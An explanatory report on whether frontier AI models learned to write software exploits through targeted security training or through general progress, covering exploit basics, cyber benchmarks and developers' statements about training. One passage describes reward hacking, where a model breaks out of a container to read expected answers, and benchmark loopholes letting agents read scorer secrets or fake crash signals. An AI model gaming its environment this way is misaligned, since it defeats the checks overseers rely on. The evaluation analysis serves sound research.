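# Does frontier models' skill at writing exploits come from targeted training or from general progress?

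## What is an exploit, and what would it mean to train a model to write one?

An exploit is a working program or input that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not permit, such as reading a private file or taking over the machine. Security researchers call the flaw a vulnerability. Writing exploits has long been specialist work. Attackers write them to break into systems, and defenders write them to show that a flaw is serious and needs urgent repair.

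Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, almost never managed to write an exploit before 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners, did so routinely. Anthropic has said that it did not train this skill explicitly and that the skill emerged from better coding, reasoning and autonomy. Others suspect that it came from training on security tasks, or from practice that models gained by breaking out of their training environments. Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording, because "trained to write exploits" has at least four meanings and "cyber capability" covers several skills that different tests measure separately.

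### From a flaw to control of the machine

Turning a flaw into an attack involves finding the vulnerability (discovery), producing an input that triggers it (reproduction) and using it to gain control (exploitation).

A toy program stores a visitor's message in a row of ten numbered boxes, one letter to a box. Box eleven holds a number that tells the program where to find its next instruction. The programmer forgot to check the length of the message. Someone who reads the code and notices the missing check has found a vulnerability. If that person then sends fifteen letters, the eleventh overwrites the number. The program looks for its next instruction in a place that does not exist and stops running, which is called a crash. An input that causes a crash is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and reachable, but the sender gains nothing beyond the crash.

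Now suppose the sender works out which part of the message ends up in box eleven and can put any number there. This partial control is called an exploit primitive. If the sender also gets their own instructions into other boxes and points box eleven at them, the program runs those instructions. The sender then has arbitrary code execution (ACE), the top grade in most exploit tests.

Real software makes each of these steps harder. It shuffles the boxes each time it starts (address space layout randomisation, or ASLR), so the sender needs a second primitive that reads memory to find out what number to write. It puts a secret value, called a stack canary, next to sensitive boxes and checks whether that value has changed. It may also confine risky code to a sandbox, a walled-off region of memory, so that taking control of the code doesn't give the sender control of anything outside.

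In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object to counting a crash as a successful exploit, because doing so ignores the steps between triggering a bug and building reusable primitives, where most models stop. Some crashes can't be turned into exploits at all, however skilled the attacker. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. That work relies mostly on reading code. Exploitation, according to Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) in *ExploitGym*, also requires precise reasoning about memory while the program runs and steady progress over a long task.

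Models may have learned to find vulnerabilities and to exploit them in different ways, so an explanation of how they gained one skill may not apply to the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found clear public evidence of a leap in exploit development but much less certain evidence of one in discovery, where earlier models were already strong.

### How a model acquires a skill

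Developers train a language model in two stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's training, tests and safeguards, describes the training data only in outline, as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A broad crawl of the internet includes vulnerability reports, patches and accounts of old exploits unless someone filters them out, so a model can know a lot about exploits before anyone gives it a security task.

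Post-training then shapes what the model does with that knowledge, and the most relevant part of it here is reinforcement learning (RL). The developer builds an RL environment, a simulated setting with a task, some tools and an automatic scorer. The model attempts the task many times, the scorer marks each attempt, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to take the kinds of steps that led up to high marks. For programming tasks, the mark is often a verifiable reward, which means it is decided by a mechanical check, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests. No human needs to grade the work, so developers can run this training at very large scale.

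Exploit writing suits this arrangement unusually well, because the attacker's code either runs or doesn't. A good exploit benchmark therefore has the same parts as a training environment, and Lee and Brumley call the result of each attempt its "reward". The only difference is whether the results are used to adjust the model. An outsider can't tell whether anyone trained on a suitable environment just from knowing that it exists.

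### Four meanings of "trained for exploits"

In its plain sense, training a model to write exploits means targeted training, where a developer chooses tasks because they exercise exploit writing and rewards the model when its exploit works. In the toy program, the model would be rewarded when the program runs the sender's own instructions.

Adjacent security training teaches related skills without the stated aim of producing exploits. The developer might reward the model for noticing the missing length check or for writing the line that repairs it. It might also use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a small purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. These puzzles blur the boundary with targeted training. ExploitGym lists two capture-the-flag collections, NYU CTF and Cybench, among the benchmarks that include exploitation, though of flaws planted in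 small programs. A developer that used such puzzles to make a model helpful to defenders could truthfully deny having aimed at exploits, yet the model would still have practised writing them on a small scale. The distinction depends on the developer's purpose, which nobody outside the company can observe.

A model can get incidental practice without a security task. Suppose it is given an ordinary programming task in a container that blocks access to the file of expected answers. If it gets around the block and the scorer marks its answer correct, training reinforces whatever it did. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend, and in this case it involves a small security breach. Test designers have to plan for the same thing. Lee and Brumley closed two loopholes in early prototypes of their benchmark that would have let an agent read the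 scorer's secret values from the disk or fake the signal of a crash. The mechanism alone does not show how often such loopholes survive in training or how much a model learns from them.

The remaining possibility is that general coding training transfers to exploit writing. This is plausible because both exploit writing and ordinary systems programming involve working out how a program lays out memory, running it, reading the failure and trying again for hours. But transfer isn't automatic. When Wang, Shi and colleagues tested models that others had fine-tuned for software engineering, none reproduced more than 2% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities, while the best general models of the time reproduced about 20%. This shows that coding practice can fail to transfer, but the models were of an earlier generation, so the result is weak evidence about today's frontier models.

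One model can have had all four kinds of experience. If a developer says it did not train a model to write exploits, the narrowest reading of that statement rules out only targeted training. The model could still have had experience with bug finding, puzzles and leaky environments.

### Higher scores without more skill

A model's score can also rise without the model learning anything new. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, budget or light fine-tuning to bring out a skill the model already has. Light fine-tuning is harder to classify because it is itself training, and the only reason to say it uncovers a skill rather than teaches one is that so little of it is used.

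Budget alone makes a large difference to test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, caps each task in its suite of short security problems at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It also uses a simple scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI acknowledges that both choices lead it to underestimate what models can do, but it keeps them so that results stay comparable over time. On larger simulations, AISI allows 100 million tokens and expects that even more would help.

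Prompting has less predictable effects. Lee and Brumley's benchmark consists of bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. They ran it with and without automatic reminders to submit partial work and keep going. With the reminders, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside V8's sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical errors ended more of its runs. Even GPT-5.5 improved only at the intermediate stages, and the number of bugs on which it got beyond the sandbox fell from two to one. In the ExploitGym experiments, the benefit of a longer time limit also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at around 15 successes within half an hour and gained almost nothing from a six-hour limit, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

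Refusals can completely hide a model's skill at writing exploits. Wang and colleagues ran most ExploitGym trials under special access programmes that switch off the developers' safety filters. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks that way. With OpenAI's default filters on and an ordinary prompt, it solved none, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used a single tool. Switching off filters does not remove refusals that a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, declined 23. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Transcripts show that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a bug unexploitable, but we can't tell from its score whether this was poor judgement or a trained reluctance.

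Developers can avoid some of this by testing a "helpful-only" version, a variant produced during training that lacks safeguards. A difference between two models' scores is evidence about their training only to the extent that both had similar budgets, tools and freedom to attempt the task.

### How the tests score a model

University researchers led ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyberGym. Anthropic built two tests. One uses targets from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source software, and the other uses version 147 of the Firefox browser. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers, built *CyScenarioBench*. AISI runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack, and describes them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

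| Test | What the model starts with | What earns full marks | Skill it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of a known bug | A crash that the official repair prevents | Reproduction |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz ladder | An entry point into a program, with no hint of a bug | Hijacking the program's flow of control | Discovery on the low rungs, exploitation on the high ones |
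| ExploitBench | A known V8 bug and its patch | ACE with standard defences on | Exploitation |
| ExploitGym | A known bug and an input that triggers it | Code execution, proved by a secret flag | Exploitation |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes in 50 categories | ACE, proved by copying a secret | Triage and exploitation |
| CyScenarioBench | An objective in a simulated organisation | Completing the whole operation | Planning and coordination |
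| AISI ranges | A foothold in a simulated network | Reaching the attacker's final goal | Chaining many steps |

CyberGym contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. A model succeeds only if its input crashes the program before the official patch but not after it. Both versions are built to halt at the first memory error. In the standard setting, level 1, the model gets a description of the bug. Level 0 withholds the description to test discovery, level 2 adds the location of the crash, and level 3 also adds the patch. The standard test no longer separates the best models. Anthropic still reported it for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 but dropped it as saturated a month later, in the Opus 5 card. Epoch AI estimates that the highest achievable score is 95% or lower, because about one description in twenty is too vague to identify the bug. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues,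 2026) introduces a successor with 920 vulnerabilities that covers discovery, proof of concept and repair.

Few other benchmarks measure discovery. In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, and that Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz ladder was perhaps the closest. The version in the Opus 5 card has about 830 entry points in 228 projects. A model earns 0.2 for a memory-safety crash, 0.4 for a primitive that writes to memory, 0.6 for control of a pointer at an address it chose, 0.8 for writing a chosen value to a chosen place, and 1.0 for taking over the flow of control. The share of targets with any score above zero mostly reflects discovery, and the strongest models reach about 80%. The number of targets with a full score reflects exploitation. The best result in that card was 13, so this measure is far from saturated.

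ExploitBench measures exploitation in the most detail. It uses 41 V8 bugs and divides the route to control into 16 capabilities on five tiers. Tier 5 is reaching the faulty code, and tier 4 is triggering the bug. Tier 3 covers primitives that work inside V8's sandbox, and tier 2 covers those that reach the memory of the whole process. Tier 1 is control of what the program executes, ending in ACE. Neither a human nor a model judges the results. For the more advanced tiers, the scorer plants fresh random values and requires the exploit to read, change or produce them. It does this in three rounds with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on one hard-coded address fails. Each attempt lasts at most 300 turns, and each turn consists of one round of thinking and one tool call.

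Published ExploitBench figures do not all use the same unit. Lee and Brumley count the bugs on which a model reached a given tier in the best of three runs. For its Opus 5 card, Anthropic ran five trials per bug with reminders and five without, and counted the complete exploits across all of them, so the maximum is 410 rather than 41. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, produced 132 by that count, so models can still improve on the test.

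ExploitGym is broader but less detailed. The first version had 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary applications and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The Opus 5 card uses 869 (502, 181 and 186), so totals from the two versions are not strictly comparable. Each task gives the model an input that triggers the bug, so the test does not cover discovery or reproduction. The model has to run code with privileges it should not have and fetch a secret flag, normally within two hours. Wang and colleagues obtained their main results with standard defences switched off. When they repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, most of the exploits failed.

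A raw percentage on ExploitGym understates a model's skill, because nobody has shown that every bug in the benchmark can lead to code execution. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the bugs could, with defences off. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the full list, but would be about 27% of the exploitable bugs if the true share is 65%, the middle of that estimate.

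The other weak point is the judge. Models often capture the flag through a bug other than the assigned one, so a second AI agent reads the transcript and decides whether the attempt counts. On 58 expert-labelled cases, a judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. One built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and accepted an exploit of the wrong bug in the other two. In the Opus 5 card, each model judges its own exploits. The flag still proves that code ran, so a judge's mistake affects only which bug the exploit is attributed to, but this is a looser check than ExploitBench's.

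The Firefox 147 test measures little besides exploitation, because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found the crashes. These fall into 50 categories, and the model under test gets five trials on each, 250 in all. It attacks Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox and other outer defences, and scores 0.5 for control of a processor register and 1.0 for a full exploit. The model can look through all the crashes and pick the most promising, so a high total does not necessarily mean that it exploited many different bugs. Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of trials, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Anthropic still reported the test in September 2026, alongside ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the OSS-Fuzz ladder.

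CyScenarioBench and the AISI ranges measure something broader. Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents, keeps them private so that models cannot have seen them, and scores tasks at three levels: single skills, sequences of steps, and whole campaigns in networks with monitoring and simulated employees. A model can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model from the company Reflection had average success rates of 43% to 60% on Irregular's individual tasks but completed no scenarios. Scores also depend on which scenarios are used. Epoch AI quotes 36.7% for Mythos 5 from Anthropic's launch post, while the Opus 5 card gives 47.0% on a subset of nine scenarios. The change of subset is the most likely reason for the difference.

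AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and the newer "Doing Life" adds basic protections such as anti-virus software. None of the three has defenders who respond to the attack. By July 2026, Opus 5 was completing "The Last Ones" in eight out of ten attempts, so that range is almost too easy to measure further progress. No model had finished "Doing Life" by then. AISI's separate suite of short tasks has also become too easy, as Mythos Preview solved its six longest problems every time, even under the token cap.

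The ranges are weak evidence about exploit writing in particular. Their designers include outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, so a model that explores thoroughly and remembers what it has found can make a lot of progress without building any new primitives.

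## What have developers said about how their models learned to write exploits?

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic described the origin of its models' security skills five times. The first description used the phrase "did not explicitly train" and the last used "intentionally avoided training". In between, Anthropic released its strongest security model with no such statement in the parts of the system card where readers would look for one. Anthropic has disclosed little else about this training, so readers have to rely heavily on these phrases.

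### Mythos Preview and the word "explicitly"

The first statement came on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and that the skills had "emerged as a downstream consequence" of better coding, reasoning and autonomy. They added that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

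"These capabilities" refers back to several paragraphs about finding previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and turning flaws into working exploits, so the denial covers both skills. It is less clear whether the denial covers bug repair, which Carlini and colleagues say improved alongside exploitation.

"Explicitly" is harder to interpret. It could mean that nobody at Anthropic chose tasks in order to teach the model to find and exploit flaws, or that no training task openly asked for a vulnerability or an exploit. If Anthropic had included some capture-the-flag puzzles because they reward patience over a long task, the statement would be true in the first sense but false in the second. The sentence could have either meaning, so it is safer to rely only on the first, which is the weaker claim.

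The statement also makes a claim about cause. A developer can know which tasks it used in training, but it can't tell from a list of them which ones produced a given skill. The figures that Carlini and colleagues give beside the claim, such as 181 working Firefox exploits compared with two for Opus 4.6, show the size of the jump but not its cause.

They do argue against one rival explanation, memorization. A model that reproduces an old, published vulnerability may simply remember it, but a zero-day can't have appeared in the training data as a known bug, so a model that finds one must have worked it out. This is a good argument about individual bugs, but it doesn't cover the general methods for turning a flaw into control of a machine. People have written about those methods for decades, and a model could have learned them from public text or practice tasks.

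Elaborate prompting is also unlikely to explain how Mythos Preview finds bugs. Carlini and colleagues ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, with a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in the program. For some of the exploit work, though, researchers built scaffolds that let the model turn vulnerabilities into exploits without human help.

At least one retelling made Anthropic's claim stronger. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic "didn't train" the model on security-related tasks. This wording omits "explicitly" and turns a statement about intended capabilities into one about training material. It would rule out training on puzzles and bug-finding exercises, which Anthropic's sentence rules out only on the stricter reading of "explicitly".

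### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to reduce the skill

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April as the first model on which it would test new cyber safeguards. In the announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company said the model's cyber skills were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview and that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". ITPro took this to mean that Anthropic had deliberately reduced the skills.

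ITPro's reading is stronger than the announcement's wording, since "experimented with efforts" could describe efforts that failed. The sentence also doesn't identify the method. Anthropic could have filtered writing about exploits out of the pretraining data. It could have removed security tasks from reinforcement learning, which would imply that earlier models had practised on some. Or it could have trained the model to decline such work or give up on it early, in which case a low score would hide a skill the model still had. The model's low score on ExploitGym doesn't show which of these happened.

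"Differentially" here means lowering one skill while leaving the others alone, which nobody would attempt without thinking that cyber skill was at least partly separable from general ability. A little evidence suggests that the attempt had some effect. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarised the model's system card as showing that Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general capabilities but similar in cyber skill. If cyber skill simply followed general skill, it should have risen a little too. But the general gain between the two models was modest, so the flat result could also be chance.

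Nine days earlier, Anthropic had presented exploit writing as a by-product of general improvement. Both statements can be true, because general training may produce the skill unless a developer takes steps to suppress it. But Anthropic's attempt to reduce the skill shows that it thought training choices could influence it, so saying the skill "emerged" does not mean it was inevitable.

### What Anthropic said of later models

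The next strong security model was Mythos 5, which Anthropic described on 9 June in a card shared with Fable 5. The two models have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that block security and biology work, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's cyber capabilities the strongest it has evaluated. In the card's executive summary, description of training data and introduction to the cyber chapter, Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained the model on security tasks.

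This silence is only weak evidence that Anthropic trained the model on cyber tasks, even though the company says it kept such tasks out of the training of the models released just before and just after Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to defenders who want a strong security model, so it had little reason to advertise that the model had no security training, even if that was true. The company may also have thought that its April statement about Mythos Preview still applied. Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests, so there was no second large jump that new security training would help explain. Fable 5 has the same weights, so any security training Mythos 5 received would also be in Fable 5, which is available to the public behind classifiers.

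Anthropic published a denial three weeks later, on 30 June, in the card for Claude Sonnet 5. It writes in the summary that any security skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training", and in the cyber chapter that it "did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks". This is a stronger claim than the one about Mythos Preview because it covers what the model was trained on, regardless of Anthropic's purpose. Bug-finding exercises and capture-the-flag puzzles are cybersecurity tasks even if a developer uses them to teach persistence. The word "deliberately" still allows for security tasks that Anthropic included without noticing, for instance in a large set of programming problems.

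Anthropic's "likely" probably expresses uncertainty about the cause, since the company presumably knows which tasks it chose. That uncertainty seems warranted. Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 across general tests and on most security tests, but it reproduced fewer of CyberGym's known vulnerabilities, which we would not expect from general progress alone.

Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and Anthropic described its training in several ways that day. In the system card's summary, Anthropic calls it a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". In the cyber chapter, it calls the model "not optimized for cyber capability" and repeats the sentence about not deliberately training on cybersecurity tasks. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, has the firmest version. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided training Opus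 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8.

Intentionally avoiding cyber training requires deciding what counts as a cyber task and keeping such tasks out, but a developer can say it "did not deliberately train" a skill without doing either. The launch post also leaves out the hedge about the cause and says the model improved at security "as a result of becoming more generally capable". The card is probably the better guide to the company's considered view because its claim is more careful.

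The claim about Opus 4.8 also comes from the launch post, which appeared almost two months after Anthropic released that model and published its card on 28 May. Anthropic did not make the same claim about Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If it had also kept cyber tasks out of Mythos Preview's training, it could have used the firmer wording in April. That it didn't is a small reason to suspect that the training included some security material. The difference in wording could also be innocent, since red-team researchers wrote the April post and may choose words differently from the people who write launch announcements. Or Anthropic may have adopted a policy of avoiding cyber tasks only after it saw what Mythos Preview could do, in which case nobody would have been screening for them before then.

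The July statements are also in some tension with the April claim that patching and exploiting improve together. By Anthropic's account, Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on some general tests and nearly equals it at finding vulnerabilities, but is far behind at exploiting them. If general improvement drives all of these skills, the gap needs another explanation. Mythos 5 may be stronger in ways the general tests don't measure, it may have had relevant practice that Opus 5 lacked, or Anthropic may have deliberately limited Opus 5's ability to write exploits. The company's statements don't establish which explanation is correct.

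### What each wording excludes

Every statement in the table is compatible with general capability gains, which is the explanation Anthropic favours. They differ in what they exclude besides.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Wording | Targeted training | Adjacent security training | Incidental practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | "did not explicitly train" it "to have these capabilities" | Excluded | Mostly open | Open |
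| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber skill | Unlikely, but not denied | Open | Open |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No statement in the summary, training section or cyber introduction | Open | Open | Open |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | "did not deliberately train" it "on cybersecurity tasks" | Excluded | Excluded if deliberate | Open |
| 24 July | Opus 5 (card) | "did not deliberately train" it "on cybersecurity tasks" | Excluded | Excluded if deliberate | Open |
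| 24 July | Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 (launch post) | "intentionally avoided training" on "cyber tasks" | Excluded | Excluded, depending on what a "cyber task" is | Open |

None of the wordings rules out incidental practice during training on other tasks. Anthropic's denials are therefore relevant to whether it taught its models security, but hardly to whether the models learned on their own by breaking rules.

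The entries for adjacent training depend on what a developer counts as cybersecurity, and the Opus 5 card shows how unclear that boundary is. When Anthropic explains why it lets all users search source code for flaws, it calls identifying bugs "a core part of the secure software development lifecycle". In the next subsection, it calls vulnerability finding "a foundational technique in cyber security". Both descriptions are fair, so a developer could classify a training task such as spotting a missing length check as either software development or cybersecurity.

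Repairs raise the same problem. In its safeguards, Anthropic counts secure coding and the patching of known vulnerabilities as benign cybersecurity work. If its training staff used that definition, avoiding cyber tasks would mean searching ordinary software maintenance for every repair that happened to close a security hole. Software projects contain many such repairs, so the staff probably used a narrower definition. In that case, Opus 5's training still included some practice at understanding and fixing vulnerabilities, classed as coding.

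The word "task" also limits the claim, because it fits post-training better than pretraining, where the model learns to predict text. Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so its training text could include public discussion of Mythos Preview's exploits from the month before, unless Anthropic filtered it out. Anthropic mentions filtering in its cards but doesn't say which subjects it filters.

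News reports blurred these distinctions further. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) stayed close to the card, describing the model as not trained specifically for cybersecurity tasks. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had avoided training it directly on "offensive" cyber tasks. Willison's summary said that Anthropic had deliberately not trained the model on how to exploit vulnerabilities. These last two versions are narrower and would allow for training in bug finding, which would explain why the model is better at finding flaws than exploiting them. Anthropic's own wording is broader. If it is accurate, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding bugs without deliberate training in that skill either, which is more surprising and more strongly supports the general-progress account.

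OpenAI said that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from earlier in 2026, to identify software vulnerabilities. In that statement, it neither claimed nor denied training the model to exploit them. The two kinds of training may differ little in practice. Carlini and colleagues point out that a standard tool can reliably tell real memory bugs from imagined ones by checking whether the program commits a memory error. A developer that wanted to reward bug finding automatically would probably use such a check, and a model trained that way would learn to trigger flaws as well as notice them.

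### How little the training sections disclose

The Mythos Preview system card has too little detail about training to check these claims. Anthropic outlines the training data in a sentence that it later reused almost unchanged for Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and it does not name the subjects that the data covers. It says that its web crawler follows website operators' instructions and does not access password-protected pages. It describes post-training, the stage where any practice at writing exploits would take place, in a single sentence about making the model an assistant that follows the values in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution.

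Anthropic describes Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way in their training sections, although it says elsewhere that it kept one of them away from cyber tasks and says nothing on the subject about the other. That description would be true whether a tenth of the post-training tasks were security puzzles or none were.

The case of Opus 4.7 suggests that the introduction to a model's card can show little sign of a known training intervention. Anthropic had said publicly that it experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills during training. Yet thezvi, reviewing that introduction, summed up the training as the standard things done in the standard ways.

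The later chapters contain somewhat more detail about training. In the alignment chapter of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic analyses transcripts from reinforcement learning. In the Mythos 5 card, it compares how often the model thinks about its grader in different groups of coding environments. Both models were evidently trained in scored simulations, and those for Mythos 5 included several kinds of coding environment, although Anthropic mentions neither fact in its description of training. These analyses cover how the models behave when they are graded and don't fully list the subjects they were trained on.

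Anthropic also does not name the models that generated Opus 5's synthetic training data. If some of that data came from a model with strong security skills and included security work, Opus 5 could have learned from those examples without attempting a cyber task itself. There is no evidence that this happened, and filters might have prevented it, but the published description doesn't rule it out.

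Anthropic has been more specific about other training data. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, it named a dataset it had trained on, taken from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles that many developers use as a reasoning test. The first version of the card mentioned only the public training puzzles, and Anthropic later corrected it to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores from a separate set on which it had not trained. Since Anthropic made this mistake about one small, clearly labelled dataset, a company could also be wrong in good faith about "cybersecurity tasks", a far larger and vaguer category.

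The most frustrating omission is the cause of the general progress that Anthropic credits with producing the exploits. The company keeps a combined index of its models' scores on many benchmarks, which rose more steeply at Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, but the card does not name those advances. The company was investigating whether AI systems had begun to speed up their own development, and it concluded that they had not done so to a dramatic degree.

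It withholds that cause as "research-sensitive", although it says it gave external reviewers more detail. If the advance was, say, a better way of training on many automatically scored tasks at once, the answer would depend heavily on whether those included security tasks. A change to pretraining would strengthen the general-progress account. Public information isn't enough to tell these two possibilities apart.

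Anthropic's Transparency Hub entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, still describes pretraining on "large, diverse datasets" followed by substantial post-training. In *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, DeepLearning.AI listed the training data and methods of Opus 5 as undisclosed, but also reported that Anthropic had intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of training. Because the data is undisclosed, readers have only Anthropic's word that those tasks were left out.

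### Why a developer might prefer one account

Anthropic has reasons to favour the emergence account whether or not it is true. One is that the account helps justify Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Carlini and colleagues called on the whole industry to act urgently, before models with similar capabilities became broadly available. That call is more persuasive if the skill comes with general progress, which every leading developer is pursuing, than if it depends on special training that other developers could choose not to do.

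The account also protects the company from the accusation that it deliberately built a tool for breaking into computers. When Willison noted that Opus 5 had not been trained to exploit vulnerabilities, he added that he hoped the US government would therefore not shut it down. His comment was an aside, but it shows how readily people treat the absence of such training as a reason for the government to be lenient.

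Anthropic also faced commercial pressure. According to Fortune, some users had complained that the restrictions on Fable 5 got in the way of legitimate coding and security work. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to trigger about 85 percent less often. A model that was never trained in hacking is easier to release with looser restrictions. In the card, however, Anthropic bases the strength of its safeguards on Opus 5's test performance, so its formal argument for release does not depend on where the skill came from.

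However, the emergence account is in some respects embarrassing for a developer, because a company that says a dangerous skill appeared without being taught is admitting that it may not foresee the next one. Attributing the skill to a particular set of tasks would be more reassuring, because the company could then promise to leave those tasks out. Anthropic moved some way towards such a promise with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but it also reported that Opus 5 had still improved substantially at security.

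OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities can also help the company market the model to defenders, who need to find vulnerabilities. The word "identify" sounds protective in a way that "exploit" would not. Like Anthropic's account, OpenAI's may not describe the training in full.

If any of these statements mislead, they seem more likely to do so by omission than by an outright lie. Many employees at a large developer know roughly what went into a model, people move between companies, and a false claim in a system card would damage the developer if it came out. A statement that is literally true but omits a lot carries much less risk. Anthropic's April statement is therefore credible on its narrow point that nobody set out to make Mythos Preview an exploit writer. It is much weaker evidence that the model had no security practice, which Anthropic has not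 claimed.

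## What evidence could separate targeted training from general progress?

A list of training tasks doesn't show what each one contributed. Settling the dispute requires comparing the model with a version trained the same way but without the security tasks. If that version wrote exploits almost as well, general progress would explain the skill, even if the original model had practised on thousands of security tasks. If it wrote hardly any, the security tasks were necessary, however good the original model is at everything else.

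How well the same model would write exploits without targeted training is a counterfactual question, and the answer depends on what the experimenter removes and what replaces it. Both models need the same size, pretraining and other post-training. The experimenter must decide whether to remove only tasks that reward working exploits or also bug finding, patching and capture-the-flag puzzles. If training simply stops earlier because those tasks are gone, the comparison model gets less practice of every kind, and some of the difference will come from less training overall. Using the freed computing time for ordinary coding tasks is fairer. Either way, the remaining environments still have loopholes, so any skill the model gains incidentally by exploiting them remains and can look like general progress.

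### Why the answer isn't a percentage

Suppose a developer could train four models and test them all on the same set of exploit tasks. The success rates here are invented.

| | Without exploit tasks in training | With exploit tasks in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% | 5% |
| Strong model | 20% | 60% |

Last year's model was weak, was trained without exploit tasks and succeeded 1% of the time. This year's model is strong, was trained with them and succeeds 60% of the time. If we count general progress first, it raises the rate from 1% to 20%, a gain of 19 points, and the exploit tasks add the other 40. If we count the tasks first, they raise the rate from 1% to 5%, and general progress adds the other 55 points. General progress therefore accounts for about a third of the 59-point gain or more than nine-tenths of it, depending on the order, and the four success rates give no reason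 to prefer either order.

One remedy is to average the two orders, which gives 37 points to general progress and 22 to targeted training. Game theorists use the same rule, the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit between partners. General progress alone adds 19 points and targeted training alone adds 4. The remaining 36 points appear only when a model has both, and splitting them equally between the two causes is a convention.

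The division of credit also depends on whether one measures success as a rate or as odds, meaning successes per failure. In the example, general progress multiplies the odds by 25 to 29, and the exploit tasks multiply them by 5 or 6. The two causes hardly interact on this scale, so general progress gets about two-thirds of the credit in either order. But the two orders agree only because of the numbers in this example, and someone who wants to know how often an attack works has no reason to prefer odds.

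When each cause strengthens the other, a claim like "general progress explains 60% of the skill" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale and the order in which to add the causes. We can still determine how much success would fall without each cause. The strong model's success rate would fall from 60% to 20% without the exploit tasks, and to 5% with the tasks but without the general progress. These losses of 40 and 55 points add up to more than the whole gain because each includes the 36 points that require both causes.

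In small models, the gain from RL has been found to depend on earlier pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on records of human chess games, then on worked lines of play, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the models that had seen more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. The same pattern appeared in a model they pretrained on mathematical text.

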